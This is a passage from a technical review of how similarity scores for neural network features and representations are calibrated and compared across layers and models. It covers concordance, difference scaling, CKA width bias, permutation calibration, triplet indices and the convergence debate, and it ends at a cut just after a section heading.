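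Noise in the score also lowers the slope. Suppose again that a score is the reference plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reference in the sample. The slope is then $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.01)$, which is 0.9 for a broad sample with $\sigma=0.3$ but 0.2 among close candidates with $\sigma=0.05$. Among the close candidates, one that scores 0.1 above the mean is on average only 0.02 above the mean on the reference, because most of its lead is error. A link function therefore depends on the mix of pairs and needs to be estimated on the mix it will be applied to.

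Two numbers can summarize the agreement. The mean absolute error is in the units of the reference, so you can compare it directly with the error you can tolerate. Lin's concordance coefficient combines scatter and bias:

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(s,r)}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+(\mu_s-\mu_r)^2}=\rho\times C$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the score and the reference, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* describes the factor $C$ as a measure of how far the best-fit line deviates from the diagonal.

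A high Pearson correlation doesn't establish absolute validity because it doesn't account for the factor $C$. It measures only how tightly the pairs follow a straight line, wherever that line is. Both metrics in the example have $\rho=0.97$, but metric A has $C=0.16$ and a concordance of 0.16, while metric B has $C=0.99$ and a concordance of 0.96.

Like other correlations, concordance depends on the range of the sample. The score with errors of 0.1 has a concordance of 0.95 in the broad sample and 0.33 among close candidates, although its mean absolute error is 0.08 in both.

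### Calibration plots

A calibration plot shows where on the scale the values go wrong. You group the pairs into bins by score and plot each bin's average reference against its average score. For a calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar r_b-\bar s_b\right|$$

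*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) presents such plots for six sentence-embedding models, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The results matter for scores that compare written descriptions of features, because these are cosines from models of this kind. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations from 0.813 to 0.864. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. The ECE ranged from 0.042 to 0.359. A cutoff of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of pairs, depending on the model, whereas people rated 24.5% of pairs at 0.8 or higher.

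A metric that gave every pair the average reference similarity would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish one pair from another, so a low ECE doesn't mean that a score is useful. The ECE also depends on the bins, since errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, replace the bins with isotonic regression, so the data determine the groups. They add a band that shows how far the fitted curve would typically deviate from the diagonal if the score were perfectly calibrated. Where the curve is flat, higher scores don't correspond to higher reference similarity.

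### Difference scaling

All these tests need a reference whose differences are meaningful, but ratings may be only ordinal. Difference scaling avoids the rating scale by asking judges which of two differences is larger. *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance* (Maloney and Knoblauch, 2020) reviews a modern version, maximum likelihood difference scaling (Maloney and Yang, 2003), and its use for visual qualities such as lightness and gloss.

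For similarity scores, the items to place on the scale are pairs of features. Suppose three pairs, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, are in order of increasing similarity, with scale values fixed at $\psi_1=0$ and $\psi_3=1$. The order alone allows $\psi_2$ to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a judge finds the increase in similarity from $P_1$ to $P_2$ larger than the increase from $P_2$ to $P_3$, $\psi_2$ must be above 0.5. With more pairs, the additional comparisons together confine the values to a narrow range.

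Judges aren't always consistent, so the model includes noise. A judge calls the step from $k$ to $l$ larger than the step from $i$ to $j$ if

$$(\psi_l-\psi_k)-(\psi_j-\psi_i)+\varepsilon>0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If one step exceeds the other by $\sigma$, the judge picks the larger step 84% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the values of $\psi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed answers most likely. According to Maloney and Knoblauch, the estimated scale changes little if the noise isn't really normal.

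Adding a constant to every $\psi$, or multiplying every $\psi$ and $\sigma$ by a positive number, leaves all the predictions unchanged. The $\psi$ values therefore form an interval scale, so you can use them to test a score's interval validity but not its absolute validity.

Ten items give 45 steps and 990 comparisons between two steps, but a judge only needs to answer some of them. Maloney and Knoblauch report that a run of 210 trials on a computer typically takes 5 to 15 minutes. In one study they describe, six people compared ten surfaces that ranged from matte to very glossy. Perceived gloss rose quickly at first, levelled off, then rose again, which a simple ranking of the surfaces would not have revealed.

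Questions about neural features would take longer, because a comparison of two steps can involve four pairs and eight features. Fixing one feature as an anchor and scaling its ten candidates reduces this to five features per question, but each anchor's scale then has its own zero and unit. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) addresses the equivalent problem for stimuli with different content by extending the method to estimate a scale across contents.

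The method makes assumptions that may not hold for similarity. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) notes that it requires the items to lie on a single dimension, in an order the researcher already knows. The method also assumes that differences add up. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, point out that people may perceive a large difference as smaller than the sum of its parts, and adapt the model to allow for this. The wording of the question can also matter. Shi and Eskew (2023), in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, warn that asking which pair is more similar is not always the opposite of asking which is more different.

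Some of these failures can be detected from the judge's answers. If the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 4 to 5, and the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the step from 5 to 6, then the step from 1 to 3 must be larger than the step from 4 to 6. A judge who often violates this rule isn't using an interval scale. Knoblauch and Maloney's *MLDS* describes software for the method that includes a test of self-consistency.

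Song and colleagues had a language model rate pairs of matched latents. With difference scaling, the same model could instead compare the differences in similarity between ten matched pairs from across the range of cosines. Plotting the resulting scale against the cosines would show whether equal differences in cosine correspond to equal differences in judged similarity.

### Ranking pairs from different layers

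A claim about values can also hide inside a ranking. Here is a metric applied to three pairs in each of two layers.

| Reference | Score in layer X | Score in layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The metric ranks each layer's pairs perfectly. It even has interval validity within each layer, since the link functions are straight lines:

$$g_X(s)=4s-3\qquad g_Y(s)=\frac{4s-1}{3}$$

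But in a single list of all six pairs, the pair from Y that scores 0.70 ranks below the pair from X that scores 0.80, even though its reference similarity is higher (0.6 versus 0.2). A cutoff of 0.75 would keep the X pair and drop the Y pair. Applying the same increasing function to every score can't fix this, because 0.80 would still map to a higher value than 0.70.

A ranking across layers therefore needs a shared link function, or at least link functions close enough that the layers' scores interleave correctly. That is already a claim about levels, so checking the order within each layer can't establish it. Applying each layer's own link function solves the problem here, and so would correcting for null baselines if unrelated pairs scored 0.75 in X and 0.25 in Y.

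Replacing the scores with percentiles within each layer would also work in this example, but only because both layers contain the same three reference similarities. If the pairs in Y were really less alike than those in X, percentiles would erase the difference.

Pooling lowers the Pearson correlation here from 1 in each layer to 0.78. Pooling can also raise the correlation if one layer has higher scores and higher reference similarities on average than the other, even when the score can't rank pairs within either layer. It is best to report the correlation within each layer beside the pooled one.

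### The same scorer on two kinds of text

Something similar happens when the context is the evaluation data. In the October preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied automated scores for written explanations of SAE latents. These scores rate an explanation of one latent rather than the similarity of two features, but people compare them across contexts in the same way. A model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between those predictions and the actual activations over all tokens.

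Chen scored the explanations of 49 latents from GPT-2 small on two sets of text, using the same commercial model, Jev, for both. One set was the snippets stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, and the other was web text cut at random positions. The average score was 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on the web text, and 44 of the 49 latents scored higher on the snippets. The Spearman correlation between the latents' rankings on the two sets was 0.732.

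The stored snippets contain a shortcut. They are 17 tokens long, and in a larger sample of 500 latents, 91.3% of the snippets that activate the latent do so most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity only on the middle token scores about 0.72 on the snippets, well above Jev, but 0.003 on the natural text. Chen doesn't attribute Jev's whole drop to the shortcut, because the natural windows are also longer and include more random text. Length alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since Jev still scored 0.476 on longer passages made by joining snippets.

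The levels are therefore not comparable across the two sets. An SAE averaging 0.45 on stored snippets may have worse explanations than one averaging 0.35 on natural text.

It is less clear how much the order changed. The Spearman correlation was 0.732, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.732 means that about 23% of pairs of latents switch order. Noise probably doesn't explain all of these reversals, because the ceilings Chen estimated from split halves were 0.925 and 0.888.

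Chen preregistered a test of whether the snippet scores followed the middle-token rule more closely than they followed the scores on natural text. They followed the rule less closely (0.512) than the natural-text scores (0.732), so the verdict on harm to the ranking was "not shown". This is a demanding criterion for harm. On synthetic rankings that mixed the two influences, the test first detected harm when the rule had a weight of 0.6. Chen notes that the test may miss a partial reordering.

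The data for a second kind of score on Neuronpedia contain a shortcut too. For this score, a language model is given an example with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. The language models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached 0.979. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks on negative examples are placed at random. This doesn't show that the language models' scores are inflated, since the models rarely followed the rule on the few examples where it was wrong. But an accuracy of 0.838 is weak evidence about an explanation's quality if a rule that doesn't use the explanation can do better.

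#### What correlation scoring ignores

Chen's first proposition states which errors a correlation can't detect. If $a$ are the actual activations and $\hat a$ the predicted ones, then

$$r(a,\alpha\hat a+\beta)=r(a,\hat a)\quad\text{for every }\alpha>0\text{ and every }\beta$$

A model whose predicted activations are all ten times too large gets the same score as one that predicts the right values. Applying a nonlinear increasing function to the predictions generally does change the score. If the actual and predicted activations are both 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1. Squaring the predictions to get 0, 1 and 4 lowers it to $6/\sqrt{39}$ (about 0.961). The score therefore tests the predictions' interval validity but not their absolute validity.

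The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can affect which scorer looks better. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Jev had an average Pearson correlation of 0.197, significantly higher than the 0.160 of GPT-4's published predictions. With Spearman correlation, Jev had 0.074 and GPT-4 had 0.083, and the difference was not quite significant. Jev's advantage therefore seems to come from the sizes of its predictions rather than their order.

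### Recalibrating or replacing a score

When a score's values are wrong, the cheapest remedy is to keep the score and apply an estimated link function. Gneiting and Resin's decomposition of the mean squared error (MSE) shows how much this can achieve:

$$\text{MSE}=\text{MCB}-\text{DSC}+\text{UNC}$$

Miscalibration (MCB) is the part of the error that disappears after isotonic recalibration. Uncertainty (UNC) is the variance of the reference, which is the error you would make by predicting the average for every pair. Discrimination (DSC) is how much the recalibrated score improves on that. The error left after recalibration is UNC − DSC. For the two metrics in the five-pair example, the values are:

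| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE before recalibration | 0.194 | 0.0057 |
| MCB | 0.194 | 0.0017 |
| DSC | 0.080 | 0.0760 |
| UNC | 0.080 | 0.0800 |
| MSE after recalibration | 0 | 0.0040 |

After the fit, metric A goes from much worse than metric B to perfect, because all of its error was miscalibration. Subtracting 0.382, its average error, from every score would remove three quarters of that error. Most of metric B's small error remains, because it comes from the two pairs it ranks in the wrong order. These figures are optimistic because they come from the same pairs used for the fit.

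Recalibrating is enough if the remaining error, excluding noise in the reference, is small enough for the decision. Otherwise, you need a different score or additional information.

Tacheny recalibrated each of the six embedding models by fitting three types of increasing function to 5,749 rated pairs, then tested them on the separate set of 1,379. The ECE fell to between 0.013 and 0.039. With a cutoff of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% before recalibration and from 78.9% to 85.9% after it. The type of function made little difference except at the top of the scale, where the simplest, a two-parameter S-shaped curve, never produced a score as high as 0.9. Isotonic regression can reach 1, but it turns some different scores into ties, so the raw scores are better for finding nearest neighbours.

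Two models' scores still put sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the models. Applying an increasing function to the scores cannot remove these differences, because it leaves the order of each model's scores unchanged.

The recalibrated values also didn't carry over to two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions and judged how related the sentences were. For three of the six models, the recalibrated values were further from these human ratings than the raw cosines were. One model's ECE on the first of these datasets rose from 0.041 to about 0.11. The models remained comparable with each other because the shift moved all their values in the same direction. A link function fitted to people's ratings of feature descriptions therefore can't replace one fitted to effects on the output.

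If the link function differs between contexts you can identify, such as layers, you can fit one for each context, provided each has enough reference pairs. If it depends on something the score doesn't measure, you have to measure that too or replace the score. In the toy network, for example, no recalibration of the absolute cosine could have separated the latents that never fired from working latents with similarly high values.

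## Comparing whole models by order and by value

Ranking several models together requires a shared link function, just as ranking across layers does. Models differ in width (the number of neurons in a layer) and depth, and these differences change the scores from some popular measures even when the models have nothing in common. Most research on this problem concerns measures that compare whole representations, but the problem can also affect scores for single features.

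### Four measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two models' activations on the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. You get the same number by taking the dot products between all inputs in each model, which gives two $n\times n$ tables, and computing the cosine between the tables. CKA lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if you rotate either representation or multiply it by a constant.

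Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by correlating their $n\times n$ tables of dissimilarities between inputs. With Spearman correlation, RSA uses only the order of the dissimilarities.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is $\min_Q\|X-YQ\|_F$, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$.

Mutual nearest neighbours looks only at which inputs are close together. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second, the score is the average overlap:

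$$\text{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose one model's single neuron gives three inputs the values 0, 1 and 10, and another model's single neuron gives them 0, 1 and 2.1. The order of the three distances is the same in both models, so RSA is 1, and so is mKNN with $k=1$. But the third input is much further from the others in the first model, and CKA is only 0.84.

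Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this hierarchy in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The distances between inputs determine the global order of those distances, which determines the order of the other inputs by distance from each input, which determines each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. Two models that agree exactly on distances must therefore agree on both orderings and on neighbours, but two models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances.

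This hierarchy concerns only order and distance within each representation, not whether the resulting scores can be compared across pairs of models.

### What unrelated models score

CKA can be high for unrelated models if they are wide. The diagonal of each model's table of dot products holds each input's product with itself, which is always positive. With many independent neurons, the products between different inputs are small in comparison. Both tables then look like the same diagonal matrix, so the cosine between them is close to 1.

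Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random activations. For widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{d_X+n+1}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{d_Y+n+1}}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 1,024 would score about 0.50, and two of width 8,192 would score 0.89. An image model of width 768 would score 0.53 with an unrelated language model of width 2,048 and 0.59 with one of width 4,096. This increase could easily be mistaken for convergence as language models grow. The real baseline is usually lower, because the neurons in a trained network are correlated, so the activations vary along fewer directions than there are neurons.

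Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image networks with brain activity recorded from people viewing the same images. CKA rose from layer to layer, even after the researchers shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched images. For MEG recordings, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonals, was zero for all the shuffled data. On the unshuffled data, it showed a small similarity for fMRI recordings and none for MEG.

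Width also inflates CKA when two models really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse a case where each neuron in one model has a correlation of $r$ with its counterpart in the other and the neurons are otherwise independent. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be $r^2$. With a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever $r$ is. Working out the averages for width $d$ gives approximately

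$$\text{CKA}\approx b+(1-b)\,r^2,\qquad b=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

If $r=0.5$, the true value is 0.25, but the measured value is about 0.63 when the models' width equals the number of inputs and 0.92 when it is eight times that number.

The baseline for mKNN depends on the number of neighbours $k$ and the number of inputs $n$, but not on width, so it can't create a spurious trend with model size. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in the first model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the second. This is also the expected score, which is about 0.01 for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$. RSA has a baseline near zero at any width, while the baselines for Procrustes similarity and CKA rise with width.

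Depth inflates scores in a different way. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layer pairs, and so more chances for a high score. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 100 layer pairs will score about 0.15 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.165. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but a deeper model still has an advantage.

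### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring the baseline for each pair of models. They shuffle one model's inputs, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves both models' widths, depths and activations as they were. The procedure is:

1. Compute the score you intend to report, such as the highest CKA over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the score again, including the search for the best layer pair. Do this $K$ times.
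3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores together with the observed one. The threshold $q$ is the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.05.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1, and replace negative results with 0:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-q}{1-q},\,0\right)$$

The procedure also gives a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed score, all divided by $K+1$.

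With 19 shuffles, for example, the threshold is the 19th of the 20 scores in ascending order, which is the highest shuffled score if the observed score is higher than all the shuffled ones.

| Pair of models | Observed | Highest of 19 shuffled scores | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10/0.48 = 0.21 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06/0.36 = 0.17 |

Both pairs have a p-value of 1/20. The large models have the higher raw score, but the small models are further above chance relative to the maximum possible. Nineteen shuffles are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but not to estimate the threshold reliably. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.

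The shuffling needs to happen before the search for the best layers. If you calibrate each layer pair separately and then report the highest calibrated score, that score still benefits from having many pairs to choose from. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that scores calibrated this way rose with the number of layers, whereas scores from calibrating the maximum itself did not.

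Calibration can reverse the order of two scores because it rescales each pair of models with a different linear function. In the example with correlated neurons, subtracting the average baseline $b$ and dividing by $1-b$ recovers $r^2$, so the correction fixes the values as well as the order. Calibration uses the threshold $q$ in place of $b$, and $q$ is slightly higher, so the calibrated score is slightly too low. Real models don't have to follow this formula, and a calibrated score of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much similarity as 0.2. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground-truth scale for representational similarity.

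The p-value is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable under the shuffle. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffle has to either move whole groups or reorder inputs only within each group.

The same method works for activation scores between SAE latents. If you match a latent with the best of 131,000 candidates, that match may score well by chance. To find out how well, you can shuffle the texts in the same way for all candidates and search again. The shuffle should move whole texts of equal length, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Decoder cosines can't be calibrated like this because they don't depend on any inputs.

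### Counting comparisons

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose two measures whose baseline hardly moves. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the probability that two models agree on which of two inputs is nearer to a third:

$$\text{TSI}=\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(d_X(i,j)-d_X(i,k))=\operatorname{sign}(d_Y(i,j)-d_Y(i,k))\big]$$

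where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are distances in the two models and $i$, $j$ and $k$ are three different inputs chosen at random. It is the triplet accuracy of the ranking tests, with one model as the reference for the other. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) uses four different inputs and asks whether the models agree on which of two separate pairs is closer together, so it tests global order.

Unrelated models agree on half of the comparisons by chance, regardless of width, number of inputs or distribution, as long as ties are rare. If a share $p_X$ of the comparisons are ties in one model and $p_Y$ in the other, the baseline is

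$$p_Xp_Y+\tfrac12(1-p_X)(1-p_Y)$$

The baseline is only 0.25 when half of one model's comparisons are ties and none of the other's are, so you would have to check for ties before using a baseline of one half on very sparse representations.

The TSI and QSI can disagree. Soares and colleagues give an example with four inputs on a line, at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is large. Moving the last input to $D+1$ doesn't change the order of the other inputs by distance from any given input, so the TSI between the old and new arrangements is 1. But the two close pairs, which had different distances, are now tied. This tie and a second new one leave only one of the three comparisons between pairs with no input in common unchanged, so the QSI is 1/3. If the last input had moved only to $D+1.1$, the QSI would be 1, because both indices register a change in distance only when it changes the outcome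 of a comparison, and all three outcomes would have stayed the same.

#### Neighbours and outliers

Without ties, a TSI of 1 is equivalent to an mKNN of 1 for every $k$ from 1 to $n-2$. A TSI slightly below 1 is much less informative about the nearest neighbours. With 1,000 inputs, each input has 498,501 pairs of other inputs to compare, and only 45 of these pairs are among its ten nearest neighbours. Shuffling every input's ten nearest neighbours would lower the TSI by less than 0.0001. For tasks that depend on the nearest neighbour, mKNN with a small $k$ or a TSI restricted to close candidates is better.

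On the other hand, a few bad inputs can't change the TSI or QSI much, because only comparisons that involve them are affected. If $m$ of $n$ inputs are unchanged, the share of triplets that contain only unchanged inputs is

$$\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}$$

With 20 outliers among 1,000 inputs, a TSI of 1 can fall to 0.94 at worst, and a QSI of 1 to 0.92. When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of inputs further and further away, CKA and mKNN eventually fell almost to zero. They attribute the fall in mKNN to its use of dot products to find neighbours. An input with very large activations can have a high dot product with many others and become a neighbour of all of them.

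You can also estimate both indices from a random sample of comparisons. Checking $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons is enough to put each estimate within $\epsilon$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, this is 18,445 comparisons, however many inputs there are. The guarantee applies only to the set of inputs being sampled, and a different set could give a different score.

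#### A value made from order

TSI uses only the order of distances inside each model, but its value has a cardinal meaning. A TSI of 0.8 means the two models give the same result for 80% of comparisons, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 means they give the same result for another 10% of all comparisons. If the reference is the share of comparisons with the same result in both models, TSI has absolute validity by definition.

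This doesn't make TSI a valid measure of anything else. Two models with a TSI of 0.8 won't necessarily behave the same way on 80% of inputs, and we would have to test whether pairs with a higher TSI behave more alike at all. Scores also need to be compared with the chance level, which is 0.5. Soares and colleagues, who compared images with text labels in CLIP models, explain that a score of 0.57 means that 57% of distance relationships carry over, but that is only 14% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

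The CLIP comparison shows the advantage of a stable baseline. Classification accuracy rose across the three models, from 63.3% to 68.1% to 75.4%, and TSI and QSI rose with it. CKA fell between the second and third models, where the embedding width changed from 512 to 768. You would expect similarity between images and labels to rise with accuracy, because CLIP's training directly rewards high cosine similarity between matching images and texts, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

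### Recovering distances from order

In the 1960s, the psychologist Roger Shepard and the statistician Joseph Kruskal developed non-metric multidimensional scaling, which turns a ranking of similarities into a map. Kruskal's method starts with an arbitrary arrangement of points in a chosen number of dimensions. It fits an isotonic regression to the distances on the map, so that the fitted distances are in the order the ranking requires, then moves the points to bring the actual distances closer to the fitted ones. It repeats these two steps until the map stops improving.

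The maps were often surprisingly accurate, even though the method used no distance values. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, explained why by proving a conjecture from that decade. The complete order of the distances among a large set of points in Euclidean space determines the points approximately, up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. As in Arias-Castro's result for anchored comparisons, the reconstruction becomes exact only in the limit, as the points fill out a region.

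The reasoning is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose that the points lie between 0 and 1 and include both ends, and that no location in between is further than $\alpha$ from the nearest point. The first point that is closer to 1 than to 0 must be just above one half. In any other arrangement with the same order, the same point must again be the first one past the middle. Repeating the argument for each half pins down points near one quarter and three quarters, and so on. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* uses this to show that, once the second arrangement has been shifted and scaled to fit, corresponding points are never further apart than

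$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac32\right)$$

For $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 0.16, which is a large error on a line of length 1. For $\alpha=0.001$, it is 0.023.

Order alone never determines a single arrangement of a finite number of points, because you can move each point slightly without changing any comparison. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) states this for points on a unit sphere, which is where feature directions lie if you compare them by cosine.

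#### Why width breaks the result

The theorem assumes a fixed number of dimensions, which suits wide models no better than it suits SAE directions. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that $n$ points in $n-2$ dimensions can satisfy any set of comparisons, even a noisy one.

The order can then give almost no information about relative distances. If each input gets an extra coordinate that is $v$ for that input and 0 for all the others, the squared distance between any two inputs rises by $2v^2$, so the order of the distances stays the same. With $2v^2=100$, a distance of 1 becomes 10.05 and a distance of 3 becomes 10.44, so the second is only 4% longer than the first instead of three times as long. RSA, mKNN, TSI and QSI would all be 1 between the representations with and without the extra coordinates. This requires as many extra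 coordinates as there are inputs, which is plausible, since some of the models that Gröger and colleagues compared had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the scores themselves can be wrong. Suppose a metric ranks all pairs of several thousand features perfectly but gives every pair a score between 0.8 and 1. With few enough dimensions, you could use the order to reconstruct a map of the relative distances between features. But you still couldn't tell from a raw score of 0.81 how similar two features are. The map would also have no unit, so you couldn't apply a cutoff to its distances without reference values.

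Real scores also contain ranking errors. In *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, Jain, Jamieson and Nowak derive error bounds for the case where each comparison may be reversed at random, but again only for points in a low-dimensional space. A similarity metric's errors may also be systematic, as when the absolute cosine gives features with opposite directions the maximum similarity score.

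### Are models converging?

A central question in a debate about what models have in common is whether their representations can match in order without matching in distances. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge towards the same representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence was that mKNN between image and language models rose with the language models' capability.

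Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, and paired each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 image models from five families, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each model pair, they took the highest score across all pairs of layers, then correlated these scores with the language models' capability.

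| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. The evidence for it concerns only the trend in similarity, because every pair of models was significantly more similar than chance on measures of both.

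A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, but a much weaker one. The figures also depend on which models are included. The paper's table has a separate row for the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA after centring, and in that row the correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.31. The only difference is that this row, like the one for Procrustes, covers 48 pairs rather than 204.

#### Shared neighbours, different distances

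Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how far apart close neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to zero unless two inputs are near each other. With $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and mostly not significant. Gröger and colleagues take this as evidence that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

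The kernel may have been too narrow for this test. At a distance of 1, it equals $e^{-50}$, so unless many inputs are much closer together than that, each input is similar only to itself. Any two models would then have nearly identical tables, and no measure based on those tables could detect agreement. With $\sigma=0.5$ or more, the similarity was significant for most pairs, although it stopped rising with capability among the largest models.

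You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses distances, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of neighbours. If the trend persists under one metric but not the other, either difference could be responsible.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. They then made a second version of this measure and of mKNN, in which each shared link counts only to the extent that the models agree on its length:

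$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln\tilde d_X-\ln\tilde d_Y|}{\theta}\right)$$

Here $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. A link 10% longer in one model than the other has a weight of 0.91 if $\theta=1$, 0.39 if $\theta=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 if $\theta=0.01$.

You and colleagues used the same inputs and the same design of 12 language models and 17 image models, with 500 shuffles for the calibration. Without distances, both measures were significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. Requiring agreement on distances weakened them about equally:

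| Tolerance $\theta$ | Share of the score that remains, mKNN | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You et al. conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances at either. They found the same pattern for videos and text.

As You and colleagues acknowledge, some of the decline in the table is inevitable because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The first row suggests that the distances don't differ wildly. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, a loss of 14.4% at $\theta=1$ would mean the distances differ by about 17%. The stronger evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened as the tolerance became stricter, which they confirmed with permutation tests. Part of the flattening could still be noise, because under a strict tolerance the score depends on a few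 links whose lengths happen to match closely.

The share of significant pairs differed between the local and global measures mainly at strict tolerances. All 204 pairs remained significant for mKNN down to $\theta=0.001$, while the share for the spanning tree fell to 98.5% at $\theta=0.01$ and 85.3% at $\theta=0.001$. At $\theta=0.0001$, the shares were 89.7% for mKNN and 40.2% for the spanning tree. This gap may not be due to the difference between local and global structure, because chance has more influence on the tree, which has 1,023 links, than on mKNN, which uses 10,240 neighbour relations with $k=10$.

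#### Doubts about both results

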